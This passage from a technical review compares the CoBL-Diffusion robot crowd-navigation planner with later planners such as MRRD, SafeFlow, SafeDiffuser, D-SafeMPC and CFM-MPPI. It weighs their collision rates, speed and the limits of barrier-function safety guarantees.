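CoBL-Diffusion took 4.8 seconds on average to generate a plan in the crowd test. A person walking at 1.25 m/s covers 6 m in that time, so if a robot waited for the plan, the crowd would be rather different by the time it started moving. Mizuta and Leung name faster sampling as a goal for future work.

Lee and colleagues measured 0.41 plans per second on a CPU and 0.71 on part of a high-end GPU, with 64 candidate paths generated at once. Their own planner produced 77 and 111 plans per second. It uses implicit maximum likelihood estimation (IMLE), which trains a network so that every recorded path has at least one generated path close to it. The network then turns noise into a path in a single pass, without repeated denoising. They combined the planner with MPPI on a real robot among one to four people, replanning up to 50 times a second. They excluded diffusion planners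 from that experiment because those planners were too slow.

CoBL-Diffusion did better as a starting point for MPPI. When MPPI refined its paths, the collision rate at 0.7 m fell from 22.2 to 8.8 per cent, the lowest of the four starting points Lee and colleagues tried. The rate was 10.2 per cent with IMLE, 11.4 per cent with a flow-matching planner and 16.4 per cent with a straight line. CoBL-Diffusion and IMLE differed by only seven scenes out of 500, so the ranking of the learned planners is uncertain, but all three led to fewer collisions than the straight line.

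Shorter time steps also reduced collisions. When MPPI started from CoBL-Diffusion's paths, it collided in 6.4 per cent of scenes with the 8-second plan divided into steps of 0.2 s instead of 0.4 s, and in 0.6 per cent with steps of 0.1 s. Lee and colleagues suggest that guidance can adjust a path more gradually when there are more steps. However, much of the gain must have another cause, because the collision rate from a straight-line start also fell, from 7.4 to 1.4 per cent. On a CPU, CoBL-Diffusion took about 10 seconds to produce the plans with the shortest steps, which is longer than the plans last.

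In their later paper on CFM-MPPI, Mizuta and Leung report that diffusion becomes less safe when it has to match the speed of their newer planner. They tested a guided diffusion model similar to CoBL-Diffusion, but not CoBL-Diffusion itself. To plan about ten times a second, they cut the 1,000 denoising steps used in training to 50 and applied guidance only during the last ten.

### Plans of fixed duration

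Sanjay and colleagues also object that every CoBL-Diffusion plan lasts the same time, whatever the distance to the goal. If a plan lasts 8 seconds, the robot has to average 3.75 m/s to cover 30 m and only 0.25 m/s to cover 2 m. This is a real limitation. A user could set an intermediate goal about 10 m ahead and replan on the way, but replanning is slow.

Their alternative, Multi-Robot Rolling Diffusion (MRRD), plans 3.2 seconds ahead, executes the first half and plans again. They trained its diffusion model on 20-second walks and gave it an extra input, "urgency", which sets how many time steps the robot should take to reach its goal. For each robot, MRRD generates paths at several urgencies, discards those that hit a person or obstacle, and keeps the fastest of the rest. If two robots' paths collide, it tries making each robot in turn avoid the collision point, and continues with the set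 of paths with the fewest collisions.

Sanjay and colleagues tested CoBL-Diffusion with 6 to 15 robots among 10 to 20 recorded pedestrians, in 50 trials for each team size. Because it plans for one robot, they had the robots plan one after another, each avoiding those that had already planned. They acknowledge that its authors did not design it for this.

With six robots, at least one CoBL-Diffusion robot hit a person in 22 per cent of trials. With 15, this rose to 54 per cent, and only 32 per cent of trials had no collision of any kind. MRRD's robots never hit each other, and they hit people in 0 per cent of trials with six robots and 8 per cent with 15.

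These rates are per trial, so they rise with the number of robots even if each robot is equally safe. If the robots' collisions with people were independent, 22 per cent for six robots and 54 per cent for 15 would both correspond to 4 to 5 per cent per robot. MRRD's 8 per cent would correspond to about 0.6 per cent per robot, so MRRD would still have a large advantage.

Fixed duration explains some of that advantage, though perhaps not in the way Sanjay and colleagues suggest. CoBL-Diffusion's robots had 8 seconds to reach goals 7 to 12 m away, so they had to average about 0.9 to 1.5 m/s, which is ordinary walking speed. MRRD's robots took 16 to 18 seconds to arrive, so they could slow down or wait for people to pass.

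CoBL-Diffusion's results also vary in a way that the paper does not explain. It hit people in 34 per cent of trials with nine robots and 38 per cent with 12, but in 70 per cent in a further experiment with ten robots on an empty map. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large in 50 trials. The further experiment also included maps with fixed obstacles, for which Sanjay and colleagues added an avoidance term to CoBL-Diffusion's guidance. On the most cluttered map, CoBL-Diffusion succeeded in none of its trials, while MRRD succeeded in 56 per cent.

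### Fixed obstacles and other kinds of robot

Two groups have tested CoBL-Diffusion without pedestrians. In *Safe Flow Matching*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own planner, SafeFlow, at moving a robot across a plane from lower left to upper right. In their test, CoBL-Diffusion's "safety" score, the share of its paths that avoided a collision, was 2.40 per cent. On a robot arm with seven joints, it was 23.21 per cent.

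The unguided Diffuser scored 10.58 per cent on the plane, so the version with safety guidance was less safe than a planner without it. In Mizuta and Leung's crowd test, guidance made the planner safer. The most likely explanation is that the adaptation or the reward coefficients did not suit the new task, so the score is weak evidence about the method as Mizuta and Leung built it.

Chauhan and Garg (2026), in *BarrierFormer*, tested CoBL-Diffusion on three robots with more complicated dynamics: one that takes acceleration commands, a car-like robot and a small quadcopter. They rewrote it in their own software, used extended barrier conditions for these robots, and replaced the pedestrian data with 50,000 runs of a standard controller that steers towards the goal. The planner looked 2.4 seconds ahead and replanned after every step. They ran 96 episodes for each robot.

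| Robot | No collision | Reached goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration-controlled | 76% | 26% | 22% |
| Car-like | 71% | 2% | 2% |
| Quadcopter | 99% | 0% | 0% |

The quadcopter's 99 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the quadcopter never reached a goal. Chauhan and Garg attribute the poor goal-reaching to local traps, in which the barrier guidance stops the robot from making progress. That fits the way the barrier gradient pushes a robot straight back from an obstacle in front of it. The training data may have made this worse, because it came from a controller that just heads for the goal, which gives the network no examples of going around obstacles. Traps are a less convincing explanation for the quadcopter, which flew in a less cluttered space where the other planners reached the goal in at least 85 per cent of episodes.

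BarrierFormer reached the goal without colliding in 90 to 98 per cent of episodes. It is a transformer that corrects the commands of a simple goal-seeking controller. During training, it predicts six steps ahead, a learned barrier function checks those steps, and an optimiser computes safer commands for the network to imitate. The trained network needs no optimiser or denoising loop and computes a command in about 5 microseconds.

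Mizuta and Leung wrote their barrier and Lyapunov rewards for a general class of robot dynamics, but tested them only on a robot that takes velocity commands. Chauhan and Garg's results suggest that the method does not carry over easily to other robots. However, Chauhan and Garg changed the training data and the planning horizon as well as the robot, and nobody has yet reported a test that changes only the robot.

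## Why guidance does not guarantee safety, and what later planners do instead

*CoBL-Diffusion* guarantees that the robot will not collide if the barrier reward is positive for every command in the plan. This follows from the forward invariance theorem, since a positive reward means that the command meets the barrier condition. The guarantee does not depend on what produces the commands, so it would also apply to a person with a joystick who met the condition at every moment.

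The algorithm does not ensure that its plans meet the condition, and the crowd test suggests that some did not. Even with everyone's path known in advance, the robot collided in 0.5 to 1 per cent of runs. A collision meant coming within 0.7 m of someone, well inside the 1 m barrier radius, so unless the robot started inside that radius, its plan must have broken the condition at some point. Plans that passed between 0.7 and 1 m from someone also broke the condition but did not count as collisions, so the share of unsafe plans by the theorem's standard may have been a good deal higher.

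### Where the guarantee fails

A push along the barrier gradient may be too small to make a command meet the safety condition. Adding 0.3 times the gradient to a command raises the reward by 0.3 times the gradient's squared length, which is 1.2d² for a person at distance d. Suppose the robot and a person are heading straight for each other at a combined 2 m/s, with a barrier rate of 1 per second and a radius of 1 m. At 3 m the reward is −4 and the push adds 10.8, much more than necessary. At 1.5 m the reward is −4.75 and the push adds only 2.7, so the reward stays negative and the command still breaks the condition. In this example, one push is enough only beyond about 2 m.

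Later denoising steps can push again, but after the last push there is still one more pass through the network and a little random noise. A command that only just met the condition may no longer meet it afterwards, though one that met it comfortably probably will. Masking switches off the push as soon as the reward turns positive, however small the margin.

The algorithm then returns the plan without checking it, although a check would take little computation. With 20 time steps and eight people, the robot would evaluate the barrier reward 160 times, using a few multiplications each time. It could discard a plan that failed and generate another. It would still need something safe to do if every plan failed, and stopping is not always safe when people are walking towards the robot.

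In the CoBL-Diffusion experiments, the barrier reward also covered only the nearest person. Suppose the robot is standing still, one person is walking towards it at 1 m/s from 1.5 m in front, and another is standing 1.6 m behind it. The barrier reward for the person in front is −1.75, so the guidance makes the robot back away at 0.9 m/s. This satisfies the condition for the person in front but breaks it for the person behind, whose reward is now −1.32. The algorithm does not detect this, because the person in front is still nearer.

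Applying a continuous-time condition to a plan made of discrete steps is a fairly harmless gap for the robot in the paper. If the robot and the person both keep a constant velocity during a step, their squared distance curves upwards over time, so h ends the step no lower than the condition's straight-line estimate. With α(h) = κh and a step of length Δt, h keeps at least a fraction 1 − κΔt of its value, so the robot stays safe throughout the step as long as κΔt is at most 1. With κ = 5 per second and steps of 0.4 s, κΔt is 2 and this guarantee no longer holds. From 1.2 m away, the condition would let the robot approach a standing person at 0.92 m/s and end the step 0.83 m away. For robots with more complicated dynamics, even a low κ may not be enough to ensure safety.

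Prediction is a more serious problem, because even a plan that meets every condition is guaranteed to be safe only if people move as predicted. With only current positions and velocities to predict from, the planner had a collision rate of 19.5 per cent. A better generator or a stricter optimiser would not correct wrong predictions.

### Barrier conditions on the denoising process

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the soft push with a strict barrier condition, but applies it to the denoising process rather than to the robot's motion. Each denoising step shifts every planned position a little, and the method treats that shift as the command. At each step, a quadratic program finds the shift that meets the condition and is closest to the one the network proposed. The condition requires a planned position inside an obstacle to move outwards and one already outside to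 stay outside.

Since denoising starts from noise, many planned positions begin inside obstacles. Xiao and colleagues therefore require only "finite-time diffusion invariance," which means that every position must enter the safe set before denoising ends and then stay there. In a maze test, all their plans met the constraints, while plans from plain Diffuser and ordinary gradient guidance broke them.

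Because the condition is strict, a position can get trapped on the edge of an obstacle while its neighbours in the plan end up somewhere else, which leaves a jump between them. In the maze, every plan from the simplest version of SafeDiffuser contained at least one such trap. Two other versions relax the condition early in denoising and tighten it later, which reduced the share of plans with traps to between 36 and 48 per cent.

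SafeDiffuser also weakens the case against using quadratic programs during denoising. A general-purpose solver took about 0.11 seconds per denoising step, or 27 seconds over the 256 steps of the maze test. But keeping only the two most violated constraints gives the program a closed-form solution, which reduced the time per step to 0.007 seconds, compared with 0.006 for plain Diffuser. CoBL-Diffusion could perhaps have used a similar shortcut.

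The guarantee covers the planned positions but not the movement between them. For example, two successive positions could lie 1.1 m to the left and 1.1 m to the right of a person. Both are outside a 1 m radius, but a robot driving straight between them would hit the person. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) makes the broader criticism that the trajectory the robot finally executes has no formal safety certificate and that the robot may be unable to follow it. Xiao and colleagues rely on a lower-level controller with its own barrier functions to keep the robot safe between planned positions. CoBL-Diffusion's condition does cover the robot's movement, but the method relies only on guidance to satisfy it.

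In their SafeFlow paper, Dai and colleagues object to both planners, arguing that barrier functions assume a safe initial state, whereas generation starts from noise, which is usually unsafe. This is a reasonable concern about a barrier condition on denoising, though Xiao and colleagues had already addressed it with their finite-time definition. It does not apply to CoBL-Diffusion, whose invariance condition applies over physical time, because every rollout starts from the robot's actual position, however noisy the commands are.

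Dai and colleagues also argue that the randomness of diffusion makes safety only probabilistic. This argument does apply to CoBL-Diffusion, because it draws its final commands at random and does not correct them afterwards.

### Flow matching and SafeFlow's remedy

SafeFlow uses flow matching, which has no randomness after the initial noise. In training, engineers pair a noise sample z₀ with a data sample z₁ and draw a straight line between them:

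z_τ = (1 − τ) z₀ + τ z₁,

where τ runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict the velocity along the line, z₁ − z₀, from the intermediate point z_τ. If the noise is −0.6 and the recorded command is 1.0 m/s, the halfway point is 0.2 and the velocity is 1.6. Many lines cross at any given point, so the network learns an average velocity there. To generate a sample, it starts from new noise and follows the learned velocities to τ = 1, often in only a few steps.

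Dai and colleagues add the smallest correction to this velocity that satisfies a barrier condition. When a planned position is inside an obstacle, h is negative, and the condition requires it to rise at a rate of at least k times its distance below zero, where k grows without limit as τ approaches 1. If k = 1/(1 − τ), a position that starts at h = −1 must reach at least −0.5 by τ = 0.5, −0.1 by τ = 0.9, and the obstacle's boundary by the end of generation.

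All of SafeFlow's paths avoided the obstacles in 1,000 trials on a two-dimensional plane and 1,000 with a robot arm. The correction raised the generation time on the plane from 0.26 to 0.38 seconds. When Dai and colleagues added the same correction to a diffusion model, every path was again safe. This undercuts their emphasis on randomness. A strict correction that tightens towards the end of generation seems to matter more than the choice between diffusion and flow matching. However, SafeFlow, like SafeDiffuser, guarantees safety only at the planned positions.

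### Guidance followed by an optimiser

*D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) keeps CoBL-Diffusion's combination of barrier and Lyapunov guidance but does not rely on it for safety. After each of the last ten of 20 denoising steps, it passes the plan to model predictive control (MPC), an optimiser that plans a short way ahead under explicit constraints. MPC searches for a trajectory close to the guided one that obeys the robot's dynamics and keeps h at zero or above at every time step. The result goes into the next denoising step. The optimiser also runs after the last random draw, so its output is the final plan.

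They also changed the guidance. To address CoBL-Diffusion's attention to only the nearest person, the barrier function combines all the obstacles through a smooth approximation of the minimum. To address its weak push at short range, the barrier coefficient increases as the robot gets closer to an obstacle.

The guidance now gives the optimiser a good starting point, because an optimiser that starts from a poor plan may run out of iterations before it finds a safe one. Sayar and colleagues tested this on a simulated Franka robot arm, with 20 evaluations in each setting. With moving obstacles, D-SafeMPC reached the goal and met all the safety constraints in 87.5 to 100 per cent of evaluations. The closest comparison is with a variant of an earlier planner, DPCC, which also puts an optimiser inside the denoising loop but has no barrier or Lyapunov guidance. It succeeded in 42.5 to 75 per cent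 of evaluations. With fixed obstacles, the DPCC variant succeeded in 90 per cent and D-SafeMPC in 80 per cent.

CoBL-Diffusion scored 10, 77.5 and 80 per cent in the three settings with moving obstacles. With fixed obstacles, it always reached the goal but scored only 5 per cent. The scenes also included a marked area that restricted the arm's movement. If CoBL-Diffusion's barrier reward covered only the obstacles, the planner had no information about this restriction, which may explain some of its failures.

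Sayar and colleagues also ran D-SafeMPC on a real arm among fixed obstacles, with the arm's dynamic limits scaled down to 5 per cent. The planner still needs the future positions of moving obstacles as input. Its safety also depends on the optimiser finding a solution in time, and the optimiser sometimes failed to do so.

### The lab's successor, CFM-MPPI

CFM-MPPI, which Mizuta and Leung released in August 2025 and revised in 2026, also adds an optimiser, but without a strict safety constraint. "CFM" stands for conditional flow matching. The network is conditioned on the robot's current state, its goal and the commands it has recently carried out, which help the new plan continue smoothly from the old one. As in CoBL-Diffusion, the network generates velocity commands and learns from the ETH pedestrian data.

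CFM-MPPI changes the guidance mainly by evaluating the rewards on a predicted final trajectory. CoBL-Diffusion evaluates them on the half-denoised plan, whose positions still contain noise. CFM-MPPI first follows the learned velocities from the current point to τ = 1 to predict the finished commands. At τ = 0.8, for example, a command of 0.9 m/s with a learned velocity of 0.5 leads to a predicted final command of 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.0 m/s. CFM-MPPI then rolls out the predicted commands, computes the rewards on the resulting trajectory, and adds their gradient to the velocity at the current point.

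In Mizuta and Leung's derivation, the gradient has a factor of (1 − τ)/τ², which falls from 0.31 at τ = 0.8 to 0.01 at τ = 0.99. They replace this factor with a constant so that the guidance stays strong as τ approaches 1. They made a similar choice in CoBL-Diffusion, where they left out the noise variance.

The planner generates 200 candidate routes, divided equally among four weights on the safety reward in the first version and five in the revised version. The routes range from direct ones at low weights to wide detours at high weights. The robot therefore no longer depends on a single compromise between safety and progress, as it did in CoBL-Diffusion.

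MPPI then refines the candidates by taking a weighted average of command sequences, in which a sequence's weight falls exponentially with its cost. At a temperature of 1, a sequence that costs 2 units more than another gets about 14 per cent of the other's weight. MPPI can also use a different robot model from the one used in training. Mizuta and Leung tested a unicycle model, which drives forwards and turns, although the network had learned from pedestrians who could move in any direction.

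Averaging can be dangerous when there are several good routes. If one sequence passes a person by moving left at 0.5 m/s and an equally good one by moving right at 0.5 m/s, their average goes straight at the person. The revised version avoids this by picking the best candidates and refining each separately. This mode selection roughly halved collisions in simulated crowds.

The planner also starts the next round from the chosen plan. It mixes the plan with noise at τ = 0.8, which retains 80 per cent of each old command, and generates from there. This skips most of the generation process and keeps successive plans similar. It may also keep the robot on an old route when the crowd changes suddenly, and Mizuta and Leung suggest adapting the amount of noise as future work.

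They tested the planner on 300 scenarios per environment, and in the revised version they did this for each robot model. The environments were UCY, the Stanford Drone Dataset (SDD), which includes faster-moving cyclists, and a simulated crowd of 20 people who react to the robot. The robot knew everyone's current position and velocity and assumed that they would keep moving in a straight line. A collision meant coming within 0.5 m of someone. The first version gives these collision rates for the unicycle robot:

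| Planner | UCY | SDD | Simulated crowd | Time per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI alone | 0.67% | 1.67% | 6.67% | 0.006 s |
| Guided flow matching alone | 5.67% | 5.00% | 22.33% | 0.036 s |
| Guided diffusion with MPPI | 0.33% | 0.67% | 2.00% | 0.12 s |
| CFM-MPPI | 0% | 0% | 1.00% | 0.076 s |

Guided flow matching alone did worst everywhere, even though it was guided by a barrier reward on predicted clean plans. MPPI alone, which had no barrier function and no learned model, collided much less often. Combining the two worked better than either alone, most clearly in the simulated crowd, where the combination had 3 collisions in 300 runs and MPPI alone had 20. On UCY, MPPI alone had two collisions and the combination had none, so those scenes provide little evidence about which planner is safer.

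CFM-MPPI and guided diffusion also had similar collision counts in the simulated crowd, with three and six respectively. CFM-MPPI had a clearer advantage in comfort and speed. On UCY, the robot's average linear acceleration was 1.6 m/s² with CFM-MPPI and 13 m/s² with guided diffusion. Mizuta and Leung suspect that diffusion does worse because it evaluates rewards on noisy plans. Doubling its denoising steps to 100 did not help, which fits that explanation, but the two planners also used different networks.

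CFM-MPPI takes less than 0.1 seconds per command, so the robot can replan about ten times a second. CoBL-Diffusion took 4.8 seconds for one plan. Frequent replanning probably explains much of the improvement, because a straight-line prediction only has to be accurate until the next update. All these tests were in simulation, and the Mizuta and Leung project page describes no trial on a physical robot.

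Control theory has a smaller role in CFM-MPPI than in CoBL-Diffusion. CFM-MPPI keeps the barrier condition as a soft reward, weighted slightly differently at earlier and later moments. It replaces the Lyapunov function with the squared distance between the plan's last position and the goal. This penalises a plan that ends far from the goal but, unlike the Lyapunov condition, does not require steady progress along the way. The refinement stage uses a penalty that rises exponentially as the robot gets closer to someone, instead of a barrier condition.

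Mizuta and Leung write that rewards in guided diffusion "do not guarantee constraint satisfaction". The rewards in their own planner, CFM-MPPI, do not guarantee it either. They present the optimiser as the part that enforces constraints, but it applies a finite penalty in a weighted average, which discourages collisions without ruling them out. CFM-MPPI is faster than CoBL-Diffusion and, on this evidence, probably safer, but it has no stronger guarantee of safety.

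### A statistical margin for prediction errors

None of these planners accounts for how wrong its predictions of people might be. The lab addressed this in a separate paper, *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026), which combines barrier functions with a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into a safety margin. IROS had accepted the paper in June 2025, according to Leung's University of Washington news page.

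Suppose engineers have 99 recorded encounters and, for each, the amount by which the robot overestimated the safety value h. They sort these errors and take the 90th smallest, say 0.4. If the robot subtracts 0.4 from its estimate of h in a new encounter, the chance that it still overestimates h is at most 10 per cent. This bound holds whatever the distribution of the errors, provided the new encounter is statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones. Conformal risk control extends the method from bounding the chance of an error to bounding the expected value of a more general loss.

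Gonzales and colleagues use it to control the errors in the barrier function's safety values, and they prove guarantees on the probability that the robot satisfies the safety constraint during an interaction. Their algorithm also adjusts the margin to the situation, so the robot does not always have to keep the distance that the most unpredictable encounters require. In their navigation experiments, the robot had fewer collisions and safety violations than with baseline methods and still usually reached its goal.

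The assurance is probabilistic, so some violations can occur. In its standard form, conformal risk control also holds only on average over encounters, not for each person. Under a 10 per cent limit, the violation rate could be much higher for people who move unusually, such as patients on crutches, if the recordings contain few of them. People may also behave differently around a robot than they did in the recordings, and the calibration would then no longer apply without further assumptions.
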